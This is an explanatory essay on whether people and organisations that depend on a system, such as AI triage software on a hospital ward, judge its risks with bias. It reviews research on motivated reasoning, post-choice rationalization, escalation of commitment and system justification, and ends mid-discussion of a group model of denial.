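# Does relying on a system bias later judgements of its risk? Evidence, and what it means for AI incident reviews

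## What is the worry, and how would bias differ from good judgement?

People and organisations often have to judge the safety of a system they already use and would find hard to give up. Railways assess their own signalling, banks assess their own trading software, and hospitals, companies and public agencies now assess AI systems they depend on every day. Researchers in several fields have asked whether such reliance distorts the judgement. Social psychologists study how wishes affect reasoning, human-factors specialists study how well people supervise machines, and researchers in medicine and law study experts who have money at stake.

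Suppose a hospital ward uses software for triage, the sorting of incoming patients by urgency. One night the software ranks a man with a developing blood infection as non-urgent. He waits four hours and ends up in intensive care. The hospital asks the ward's senior staff to find out what happened and to say whether the software is safe enough to keep. By then the ward has used the software for two years and given up two of its four triage posts, and its newer nurses have never triaged patients by hand.

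Real institutions are moving in this direction. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a cancer centre in North Carolina tested an AI agent on its patient phone line. During the trial, the proportion of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds, and the centre is now introducing the agent at all eight of its sites. The article mentions no harm to patients, but if the centre stopped using the agent, it would have to find nurses to take the calls. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a research review, also cites several studies in which AI assistance reduced the triage workload and left staff more time for direct care.

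The operator is the person or organisation that runs or works with a system in daily practice, here the ward and its nurses. Their dependence is how much worse off they would be without the system, in work, money, skill or reputation. A non-user is someone who does not depend on the system under review, even if they use others of the same kind, so a nurse from a hospital with a rival product would count. The staff do two tasks that are easy to confuse, and either could lead to their losing the software. A risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and it can take place before anything has gone wrong. An incident review investigates what happened in a failure or near miss, why it happened, and what should change.

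The worry is that people who rely on a system want to find it "safe enough", and that this wish affects their judgement without their noticing. They have a conflict of interest, which means their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will influence their professional judgement, whether or not it does. A judgement is biased when it departs systematically from what the evidence supports, so a favourable judgement isn't necessarily biased. For example, Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, estimated that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, along with 45 to 120 extra false alarms. Those figures come from a model with assumed inputs, and they found no proof yet of better outcomes for patients. Still, a ward could harm a patient while using such a tool and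 harm more patients without it.

### How a wish could affect a judgement

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is the standard account of the psychology. It draws together a large body of experiments and sorts the motives in them into two kinds: accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Motivated reasoning, in the sense that matters for the ward, is reasoning in which a directional goal affects how someone seeks, weighs or remembers evidence.

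Accuracy goals mostly help. People who expect to justify their judgements to others think in more complex ways and cling less to first impressions. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, though, this expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Kunda also suspected that high stakes might increase bias when someone wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, because a person with more to lose may work harder to justify the answer she hopes for. Nobody had tested this properly in 1990. Later experiments are somewhat reassuring, since paying or prompting people to be accurate has reduced motivated reasoning to a degree.

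With a directional goal, on Kunda's account, people still try to be rational. They set out to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and the wish acts on the materials they reach for. One route is memory. A nurse who hopes the software is sound may recall the night it caught a heart attack more readily than the night it let one through. Another is the choice of rules for handling evidence: she may object that a single incident proves nothing, and then accept a single good catch as proof of quality. In one experiment people read about a hit-and-run in which a witness identified a green cab. Readers of this puzzle typically ignore how common green cabs are, but those whom the experimenters told to answer as the green cab company's lawyer suddenly made use of that figure. (They may simply have thought harder. The design could not exclude it, as Kunda conceded.)

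The nurse feels objective because she has built a case. Needing a case also limits her bias, since people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. A quiz experiment by William Klein and Kunda shows both the bias and its limit. Participants watched a man get a perfect score at history trivia. Those who expected to play with him rated his ability higher than those who expected to play against him. The second group attributed more of his score to luck, but still rated him above average. Participants had not chosen their roles, and the roles carried no information about the man's ability, so neither self-selection nor prior belief explains the difference.

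In a study closer to a judgement of risk, women and men read an article about the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably held the same general beliefs about coffee but were not at risk from the danger the article described.

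*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) concluded that researchers have replicated the theory's basic effect many times, across topics and methods, but that selective memory plays a small and variable role. The clearest evidence is that people judge the same sort of information more favourably when it suits them, particularly if it is ambiguous. For the ward, then, how the nurses interpret an ambiguous incident file is probably a greater concern than what they remember about the software.

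### Five reasons for a favourable rating

Suppose the hospital asks the nurses and a group of non-users to rate the software, and the nurses rate it as safer. Motivated reasoning would explain the gap. Detecting it requires changing what the nurses stand to lose without changing what they know. For example, the hospital could choose half of them at random and tell them, truthfully, that their unit will switch to another product next month whatever the review finds. If that half take the incident report more seriously than their colleagues do, having a stake in the software was affecting the nurses' judgement.

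The nurses may also never have seen the failures. A patient whom the software wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, or get better by luck, and no one on the ward hears of it. Heavy users can also miss errors through automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Both can happen without the nurses wanting to reach any particular conclusion. If nurses are shown the full record and their ratings then match those of the non-users, they lacked information. Part of that record has to come from outside the ward. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) described one new source, a patient-safety organisation's network to which care providers can now report AI-related problems. But people tend to seek out information that suits them, so nurses who could have looked at the record and did not may have had a motive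 for not looking.

But the nurses may be right. Two years of daily work can teach someone where a tool fails and how to catch the failure in time, and an outsider with a manual may overrate dangers that the ward already manages. If the nurses know the software, they should predict its mistakes in fifty new cases better than non-users do, and their confidence should match their accuracy. If they merely like it, they should do no better than non-users and would probably predict too few errors.

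Self-selection can produce the same gap without anyone changing their mind. If trusting people volunteer to use the software and wary people avoid it, users will rate it as safer from the first day. Kunda raised this problem about an early study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. The smokers may already have thought smoking fairly harmless before they read the report. Ratings from before the software arrived would show which explanation is right, as would comparing wards that asked for it with wards where management imposed it.

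Finally, the nurses may think the software is dangerous but say otherwise, to protect their jobs or their manager. This is misreporting, and it differs from motivated reasoning because the nurse does not believe what she says. If nurses are misreporting, their anonymous answers should be harsher than their signed ones. Their conduct can also reveal it, as when they vouch for the software in writing but quietly re-check every patient by hand. A nurse whose motivated reasoning has led her to trust the software will give the same answer in private and will not re-check.

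These explanations can all hold at once on one ward, which is a reason to run more than one of the tests.

### A worked example

Real knowledge and motivated reasoning are the hardest pair to separate, because both leave a user less alarmed by bad news. A little probability theory helps. Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply the odds she gave beforehand (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is:

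odds of "unsafe" after the incident = odds of "unsafe" before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an even-handed non-user starts with a 20% chance that the software is unsafe, which is odds of 1:4. Suppose also that an incident like the one on the ward is three times as likely with an unsafe tool as with a safe one. That ratio is invented, but it should be modest because acceptable triage often goes wrong. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* gives reported error rates of 14.5% to 33% even with validated methods. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, AI tools ranked between 2% and 17.2% of patients as less urgent than they were, and none of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. One harmed patient is therefore evidence against the software, but far from conclusive. It raises the non-user's odds of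 "unsafe" from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%.

A second reviewer also starts at 20% but depends on the software. She finds reasons to treat the incident as only 1.5 times as likely with an unsafe tool as with a safe one, and arrives at a 27% probability that the tool is unsafe. A third reviewer is an experienced user whose prior odds of safety are 20 to 1, soundly based on audited cases. She gives the incident its full weight and arrives at 13%. The table shows how all three reviewers' estimates change after further incidents of the same kind, assuming the incidents are independent.

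| Reviewer | Chance of "unsafe" before | Weight given to each incident | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed non-user | 20% | 3 | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| Dependent reviewer who discounts | 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 36% | 46% |
| Experienced user | 5% | 3 | 13% | 31% | 57% |

Comparing ratings after the first incident would identify the wrong person as biased. The experienced user gives the lowest rating but has made no mistake, while the biased reviewer's rating looks moderate because it falls between hers and the non-user's. The biased reviewer's error is to discount the evidence, as the weight column shows, and the experienced user's concern overtakes the reviewer's only after three incidents. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, defines motivated reasoning in the same way: the motive determines the likelihood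 ratio, which is the weight given to the evidence. He adds that a person's failure to change her mind therefore proves little, because she may have given the evidence full weight and still had strong grounds for her old view. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) concludes that one has to examine the steps of an analysis, since two analysts can reach the same conclusion, one honestly and the other dishonestly.

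Discounting a report can be justified. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably suspect the source of a report that contradicts it. If the nurses know that the ward's event log had a faulty clock, 1.5 may be the correct weight. But a strong prior can itself come from earlier wishful reading. The arithmetic then looks correct while the starting odds hide the bias, so the experienced user's 20 to 1 has to rest on something that others can check.

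The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a real incident, but experiments can get round this. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler asked people for their median guess at some fact, then showed them a message saying that the truth was above or below it. Because people consider the truth equally likely to be on either side of their median, neither message should change a Bayesian's view of whether its source is reliable. Yet people trusted the welcome message more. In four experiments with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) compared people who rated a study's methods without knowing its results with people who knew them. Prior beliefs and preferences each contributed to the bias.

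Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias by varying when people learned which side they were on. A rational judge should reach the same belief whether she learns this before or after seeing the evidence. In the first experiment, Americans evaluated ballot propositions and learned, early or late, which party's politicians supported them. The order made no difference. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Evaluating a ballot proposition is very different from reviewing an incident, but the result suggests that a nurse who reads the incident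 file to defend her ward is more likely to misjudge it than one who uses the software and only has to say what she thinks.

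## Does choosing a tool change how people judge it afterwards?

Nurses may use triage software they never asked for, but someone at the hospital compared the products and chose one. If that person now has to say whether the software is safe, she is judging her own decision as well as the product. Post-decision rationalization means coming to rate an option more highly because one has chosen it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, but for most of that time their method would have shown an effect even if none existed.

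The idea comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and will change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A choice between two good options nearly always creates such a conflict, because the rejected option has merits and the chosen one has faults. A buyer can't easily undo the purchase, but she can decide that the faults are minor and that the other product wasn't so good. According to the theory, the closer the decision was, the more pressure she should feel to do this.

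### The free-choice experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm tested the theory on 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota. Each woman rated how desirable she found eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. As payment, she could keep one of two products he offered. He told her a schedule had set the pair, but he had picked it from her ratings. For a hard choice, the two products were about a point apart in her ratings, and for an easy one, two or three points apart. He then boxed up the one she chose, put it with her belongings and asked her to rate all eight again.

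After a hard choice, the chosen item's average rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected item's fell by 0.66, so the gap between them widened by 0.92. After an easy choice it widened by 0.62, a difference that could have been chance. (These figures are corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle.) But some women also read short reports on both items, with good and bad points, before they rated them again. Among them the gap widened by 0.79 after a hard choice and by only 0.11 after an easy one, as the theory predicted. Brehm also gave 30 women an item without offering any choice, and their average rating of it, corrected in the same way, changed by 0.00.

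In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster asked 141 people placing two-dollar bets at a racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning on a seven-point scale. They asked 69 of them in the last half-minute before the bet and the other 72 in the half-minute after it. The median rating was about 3.5 before and 4.8 after, although nothing about the horses had changed. *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) reports a similar result for visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were interviewed just before or just after committing themselves to a game of chance.

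The bettors were estimating a probability, which is closer to judging risk than rating a toaster is. The design has a small weakness. People who lost confidence at the window and left without betting could appear only in the group interviewed before betting, which would lower that group's average even if placing a bet changed nobody's mind. Half a minute leaves little time for this, so these departures probably explain little of the difference.

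### How an effect can appear when nobody has changed their mind

Psychologists repeated Brehm's experiment for half a century, with posters, foods and jobs, and with participants who included people with amnesia. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), proved that the experiment will produce a widening gap whenever three conditions hold, all of which are hard to deny: people's ratings partly reflect their preferences, their choices partly reflect them too, and the ratings are an imperfect measure.

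Suppose 100 hospital managers compare two triage products and each of them gives both products 6 out of 10. Half of the managers really like product A at 7 and product B at 5, and the other half feel the reverse. Their first ratings missed the difference because people are hurried and ratings are noisy. Suppose also that none of them ever changes her mind. When the managers choose, 80 pick the product they really prefer and 20, for whatever reason, pick the other. They then rate both products again, and this time the noise averages out:

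chosen product: (80 × 7 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 6.6

rejected product: (80 × 5 + 20 × 7) ÷ 100 = 5.4

The gap has grown from zero to 1.2 points. An experimenter following Brehm would conclude that choosing had changed the managers' minds, when in fact their choices had revealed preferences that the first ratings missed. An ordinary control group, in which another 100 managers rate the products twice and never choose, wouldn't expose the mistake. The experimenter can't sort that group's products into chosen and rejected, and each product averages 6 both times, so it looks as if only the managers who chose have changed.

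The general proof works the same way. Suppose A starts D points ahead of B. If preferences are stable, A's average lead in the second round is still D. But people who choose A like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. So A's lead must average more than D among those who choose A and less than D among those who choose B. The experimenter counts both differences as movement towards the chosen product.

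Chen and Risen found the same oversight in an experiment with four-year-olds. The children had seemed to like three stickers, A, B and C, equally. They chose between A and B, and then between C and the sticker they had rejected, B. They took B over C only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50% and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. B beats C in only one of these orders, so children should choose B about a third of the time even if rejecting it has no effect.

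Brehm's safeguards don't solve the problem. He left out 48 women who had chosen the item they rated lower, and checked that leaving them out could not explain his main results. Their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of whatever they chose. Dissonance would explain that shift, but Chen and Risen's proof predicts the same shift for people with fixed preferences. The contrast between hard and easy choices doesn't show that preferences changed either. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never moved. Hard choices produced a clear gap and easy choices hardly any, because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings.

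To see how much of the effect was real, Chen and Risen asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second, without knowing beforehand that they would be asked to choose. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who had already chosen. The prints that the other students would later choose and reject moved apart by 1.75 places, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

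Most of those students had little reason to rationalize, since each made a dozen choices and expected to take home only one print. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The figures were 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not (p = 0.06, just short of statistical significance). About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artefact, though the rest might have been real.

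### What remains of the effect

Researchers have since repeated the experiment in ways that remove the artefact. Some use Chen and Risen's comparison group, who choose only after rating everything twice. Others make sure the choice can't reveal a preference. In one study that Izuma and Murayama reviewed, participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed meaningless strings of letters. Participants still came to like the destinations they believed they had picked, but their liking did not change when a computer picked for them. The evidence for this was fairly weak, as it passed the usual threshold only on a more lenient, one-sided test.

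Izuma and Murayama pooled four experiments that had dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, had estimated it at 0.61. The best guide is now a larger meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is between small and medium by convention. They found no evidence that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect.

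So choosing something does seem to make people like it more, but it is less clear that choosing changes what they believe about risk. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reported a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, with incentives for participants, and found no effect of choosing. The racetrack study points the other way, but it is older and much smaller. A safety rating can also be mistaken in a way that a preference for a poster can't, so a manager with incident figures in front of her has less freedom to adjust her opinion than someone looking at a Monet print, unless the figures are ambiguous.

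### Arguing for something without having chosen it

Dissonance theory also makes a prediction about people who act against their own opinions, but this prediction has less support. In an induced-compliance experiment, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter either reminds them that they may refuse or tells them to write it. The usual version of the theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will move further towards the essay's position, because the others can tell themselves they had no choice.

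Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants, more than any earlier study of dissonance. In most laboratories, students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university. The reminder made them feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, students who heard the reminder averaged 2.60 and those instructed to write averaged 2.66 (d = −0.03, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). A third group, who wrote about other topics, averaged 2.14, slightly less favourable than the students who heard the reminder (d = 0.26).

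This result counts against the claim that people change their attitudes because they feel free to refuse. It doesn't explain why the essay writers' attitudes changed at all. They may have been resolving a conflict, as Festinger would have said, or they may have persuaded themselves while listing arguments. Students who felt more uncomfortable while writing ended up less favourable to the policy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their attitudes to escape discomfort. But the policy's firmest opponents probably found the essay most uncomfortable to write and were also the hardest to persuade, which could explain this pattern.

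Critics objected that many of the students who had been told what to do still felt fairly free, citing an average rating near the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that researchers in nine earlier studies had found even higher averages for such groups and still counted their results as support for dissonance theory. Earlier experiments of this type also had only about 17 people per condition on average. Sleegers and colleagues agreed that they had tested only one experimental method and had not disproved the theory. Nobody in their experiment chose between two products, so it doesn't affect the 0.40 figure from the free-choice studies.

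The small shift among students who had merely followed instructions is the useful finding for the ward. If management tells a nurse to write the case for the software or promote it to colleagues, she may come to think slightly better of it even though she had no say in buying it. Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment suggests the same, since people who had to argue for a side judged the evidence more in its favour.

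### Judging one's own decision after it goes wrong

Escalation of commitment means continuing to back a course of action after bad results because one was responsible for starting it, as when a procurement manager keeps backing a product she picked despite bad news about it. The classic demonstration is Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in which 240 business students played a company's finance chief. Half of them put $10 million of research money into one of the company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed over the next five years, and then split a further $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first.

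Students who had picked the division and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. In the other three conditions, where someone else had picked the division, it had done well, or both, the average was between $8 million and $9.5 million.

Chen and Risen's objection could apply to this design too, because students who picked a division presumably had some reason to believe in it, whereas students who inherited the decision might have disagreed with it from the start. But belief in a division should make people generous after good results too. After good results, the students who had made the original decision gave under $1 million more than those who had inherited it, compared with over $3.5 million more after bad results. Prior belief therefore probably explains only a small part of the effect. More serious limitations are that the money was imaginary and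 that giving more research money to a struggling division isn't obviously a mistake.

In 1988 F. David Schoorman looked for the same bias in a real workplace, using performance ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Some supervisors had taken part in the decision to hire or promote the person they were now rating. Those who had favoured the candidate gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part, and those who had opposed the candidate but been overruled gave lower ones. The higher ratings may not show bias, however, because a supervisor who argued for someone may have spotted real ability, and may also have helped that person do better work afterwards. Similarly, triage software may work better under the manager who chose it, because she understood it well and took care to install it properly.

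In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When a borrower stops paying, the bank has to set money aside for the expected loss and eventually write off the loan, but its managers have some discretion over when, so reluctance to admit a failure can show up in the accounts. Banks whose senior managers had left went on to set aside more for losses and write off more bad loans. This fits the idea that the departing managers had been slow to give up on loans they were responsible for, and that their successors found it easier.

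Two other explanations are plausible. Boards sometimes dismiss managers because the loans have gone bad, in which case the bad loans caused both the departure and the write-offs. New managers also have a reason to recognise losses early, because they can blame their predecessors and later profits will look better. If so, some successors may have been too harsh, and the difference between old and new managers overstates the old managers' bias. Fixed terms would allow a cleaner test, because people would leave on schedule whatever the state of the loans. Some banks already rotate their loan officers this way, and some countries require companies to change auditors.

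There is a little direct evidence on whether bringing in someone else helps. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon examined two standard recommendations about escalation in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but no support for the other recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure.

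### The manager who bought the software and the nurse who was handed it

Suppose the hospital's procurement manager and a night nurse both read the file on the man with the blood infection. The manager compared several products, defended one to the board and signed a three-year contract. The software was already in use when the nurse started work.

The manager may be biased for two reasons. First, she chose the product, so she probably likes it somewhat more than she otherwise would, if results from posters and holidays carry over to software. The terms of the contract may also matter. In a study of photography students by the psychologists Gilbert and Ebert, those who could still change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than those who could not. If that holds for software, a manager with a break clause would stay more critical than one who can't leave the contract.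 Second, now that a patient has come to harm, she is responsible for a decision with a bad result, as Staw's students were when they put in more money. She might ask for extra training or an upgrade when she ought to consider withdrawing the product. But training or an upgrade could be the right response, so asking for one doesn't prove she is biased.

The hospital would find this bias hard to measure. Comparing the manager's score for the software before the purchase with her score today would prove little, since she may have chosen it for merits that her first score didn't capture. The hospital could instead give the same incident file to her and to a manager who inherited a contract for the same product, and compare their answers. However, the second manager might be inclined to find fault with her predecessor's choice.

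Like the nurse, 30 women in Brehm's study were given an item, and their ratings of it did not change. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't undermine that result, because Brehm did not sort those women by their choices. In the holiday experiment, people's liking also did not change when a computer picked for them. Both studies were short and neither involved using the product for two years, but they give no reason to expect the nurse to overrate software merely because her employer gave it to her. If she does, the cause is more likely something else, such as dependence, which can develop without any choice.

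If the nurse had sat on the selection panel and argued for this product, she would share some of the manager's reasons to defend it. If she had opposed it and been overruled, Schoorman's results suggest that she might be unduly hard on it. Hospitals have good reason to consult nurses before buying triage software, because nurses know the work. But consulting more nurses leaves fewer who can later review the software without also reviewing their own advice.

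## Does depending on a system make people see it as safer?

The night nurse who inherited the triage software has no purchase decision to defend, but she does depend on it. She has never sorted patients by hand, so her shifts would become much harder if the hospital withdrew it. Some social psychologists predict that people will think better of something they can't do without, but dependence might instead make her the software's sharpest critic, since she has to deal with its faults.

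The prediction comes from the theory of system justification, a proposed tendency for people to see the arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory in 1994 to explain why people often defend societies that treat them badly. On this account, criticising something you need is uncomfortable, and deciding that it deserves your trust is easier. *On Social Stability and Social Change* lists dependence as one of four circumstances that bring out this tendency. The others are a threat to the system, being unable to leave it, and feeling little personal control.

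People can come to like things they did not choose. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) varied what Americans read about the likely result of the 2000 presidential election. Both Republicans and Democrats found a candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely. But nobody in that study was especially dependent on the winner, so later experiments tried to change how dependent people felt.

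### Making people feel dependent

In *Inequality, Discrimination, and the Power of the Status Quo* (2009), Aaron Kay and colleagues gave Canadian students one of two short passages. One described the "enormously broad effects" that their country had on them, through taxes, jobs, health care and even their chances of a happy marriage. The other made the same claims about their university. Students became more supportive of the funding decisions of whichever institution they had read about. This match is the experiment's best feature, because a passage that merely put students in a good mood should have raised their support for both institutions. In another experiment, feeling more dependent made people more willing to defend the make-up of their governing body.

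Van der Toorn, in *The Legitimation of Inequality*, summarises five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. In three surveys, covering educational, political and legal settings, people who depended more on an authority also trusted it and deferred to it more. The other two studies were experiments that assigned participants to high or low dependence on an authority. The highly dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and were more willing to go along with its further requests. They also judged their own outcomes to be better, although both groups had received the same outcomes. This last result is the most relevant to the ward because it concerns how well people thought an authority had performed, not just whether they would obey it.

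Surveys alone would prove much less. In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) surveyed a representative sample of American employees and found that those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. But people who respect their boss may stay longer and come to depend on the job as a result.

Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, studied dependence indirectly, by making a subject hard to understand. They gave 48 students a description of two experimental methods of generating energy. Half read a plain version and half read one full of jargon. Trust in the public bodies that would manage the technology averaged 5.39 out of 9 after the plain version and 6.31 after the jargon (d = 0.61). Other things being equal, though, people should be less confident that anyone can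 manage a technology if it is more complicated.

A second experiment, in which 46 students read about a biofuel, produced a similar gap. The students also rated how well various pictures represented the relationship between government and public. Those who had read the difficult version gave higher ratings to pictures of a dependent public (5.13 against 4.28), and students who gave such ratings tended to trust the government more. Shepherd and Kay concluded that confusion makes people feel dependent and that dependence makes them trust. But they had changed only how confusing the text was, so confused students might have trusted the specialists for some other reason, such as a sensible habit of deferring to people who know more, and felt dependent as a by-product. The samples were also small, and the main results only just reached statistical significance.

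### Objections and contrary results

Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2016), in *The System Justification Conundrum*, object that nobody has separated dependence from self-interest. The passage about the country lists things people want for themselves. To check that the passage had worked, Kay's team asked students whether the government's decisions "affect me personally", which is also a question about their interests. The team had argued that dependence was distinct because the passage left students' self-esteem unchanged, but self-esteem is a poor measure of what someone stands to lose.

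This is a serious problem for system justification theory, which holds that people defend systems even against their own interests. It matters less for the ward, because depending on the software gives the nurse an interest in keeping it. If self-interest explains why people defend what they depend on, her judgement of the software could still be biased.

A much larger experiment had a contrary result that is harder to set aside. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine a flood. In one version, it had damaged the family home and left the family short of food. In the other, the family had lost only a car they used at weekends. The students in greater need rated the government as slightly less legitimate (3.74 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). Dependence made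 a difference in three of the five countries, and only among students who learned that they would get no help. Fairness mattered far more. A government that compensated everyone in proportion to their losses scored 4.31, and one that left out the farmers scored 3.41.

Imagining a flood differs greatly from depending on a system for years, and Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledged that students who imagined losing a car may have looked to an insurer instead of the government. But they note that most of the evidence supporting the theory comes from North America. They also cite Mark Brandt's analysis of large international surveys, which did not find the greater trust in authorities that the theory predicts among people with low incomes or other signs of disadvantage. The flood study also suggests a plausible limit to the effect. People may think well of a system they depend on until it lets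 them down, and then resent it all the more. A nurse who had to explain the four-hour wait to the patient's family might feel this way.

Replications are scarce. Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated a 2010 experiment that began with the same passage about depending on one's country. With 41 students, the original researchers had found that describing environmental protection as patriotic persuaded people who strongly defended the status quo. With 567 American adults, Kim and colleagues found no such effect on people's intentions, but they did find one on the petitions people agreed to sign. Both groups they compared had read the dependence passage, so the result doesn't show whether the passage itself changes anyone's mind. It is still a reason to be wary of small experiments in this field.

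People may also favour an existing system without depending on it. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* reports three studies in which people demanded stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone. That tendency alone could lead a nurse who uses the software, or a visitor who never has, to demand stronger reasons for withdrawing it than for keeping it.

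### When denial pays

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens asked when workers in a hazardous job would gain by believing it is safe. They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they have formed it.

At first there is no way to reduce the danger, so a worker who recognises it gets nothing in return except fear. Later, safety equipment comes on the market. By then, a worker who has persuaded himself that the job is safe sees no reason to buy it. In simplified notation, let p be the true chance of an accident, L the loss it would cause him, and K the price of equipment that would prevent it. The equipment is worth buying if pL is greater than K. Let F be what it costs him, while he waits, to live with enough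 fear that he will buy the equipment when it comes. Denial pays when

F > pL − K

A worker is better off deceiving himself if the fear he escapes would be worse than the loss he can expect from going unprotected. Suppose he has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost him $300,000, and the equipment that would prevent it costs $1,000. Going without it loses him $2,000 on average (the $3,000 expected cost of an accident minus the $1,000 he saves). If he would pay more than $2,000 to be rid of the fear, he is better off believing the job is safe. A law requiring the equipment could then help him, because he would be protected without having to be afraid first.

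In this model, the worker is the one who gets hurt. When triage software fails, most of the harm falls on the patient. The nurse may feel guilty or face discipline, but she bears less of L than a miner who ignores a bad roof. If recognising the danger frightens them both equally, she loses less by denying it.

Real workers don't seem to deny danger entirely. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with the industry's injury rate. In the safest industries, such as the manufacture of women's outerwear, the share was 24%. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites an earlier finding that workers who saw risks in their job also earned extra pay for them. These results show that workers can tell a dangerous industry from a safe one. They don't rule out a milder bias, because if all workers halved their estimate of their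 own risk, loggers would still report more danger than dressmakers.

### When colleagues look away too

Akerlof and Dickens's worker makes up his mind alone, but a nurse has colleagues who have heard about the same incident. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) worked out when one person's denial makes denial more tempting for others. In his model, the members of a group share a project and receive the same news about it. Each can accept bad news or explain it away, and then either stop or carry on. Someone who explains it away feels hopeful for a while, but risks carrying on when she should stop.

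In slightly simpler symbols than Bénabou's, what a member eventually gets, before the cost of her own effort, is

value of the project × [(1 − d) × her own effort + d × the others' average effort]

A person's effort is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she stops. The share of her result that depends on the others is d. The project's value is G after good news and B after bad news, where B is lower than G and may be negative.

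Denial spreads when it harms the other members (B is negative) and limits itself when it benefits them (B is positive). Suppose B is −5 and d is 0.8. If a member's colleagues have all accepted the bad news and stopped, she can expect 0 if she accepts it too. If they are all carrying on, accepting the news means expecting a loss of 4, because she must recognise both that the project is failing and that her colleagues are making things worse. She therefore has more reason to deny the news when they do. If B is instead +2, the project still does some good after bad news, so her colleagues' misplaced optimism earns her 1.6 and makes the truth easier to accept.

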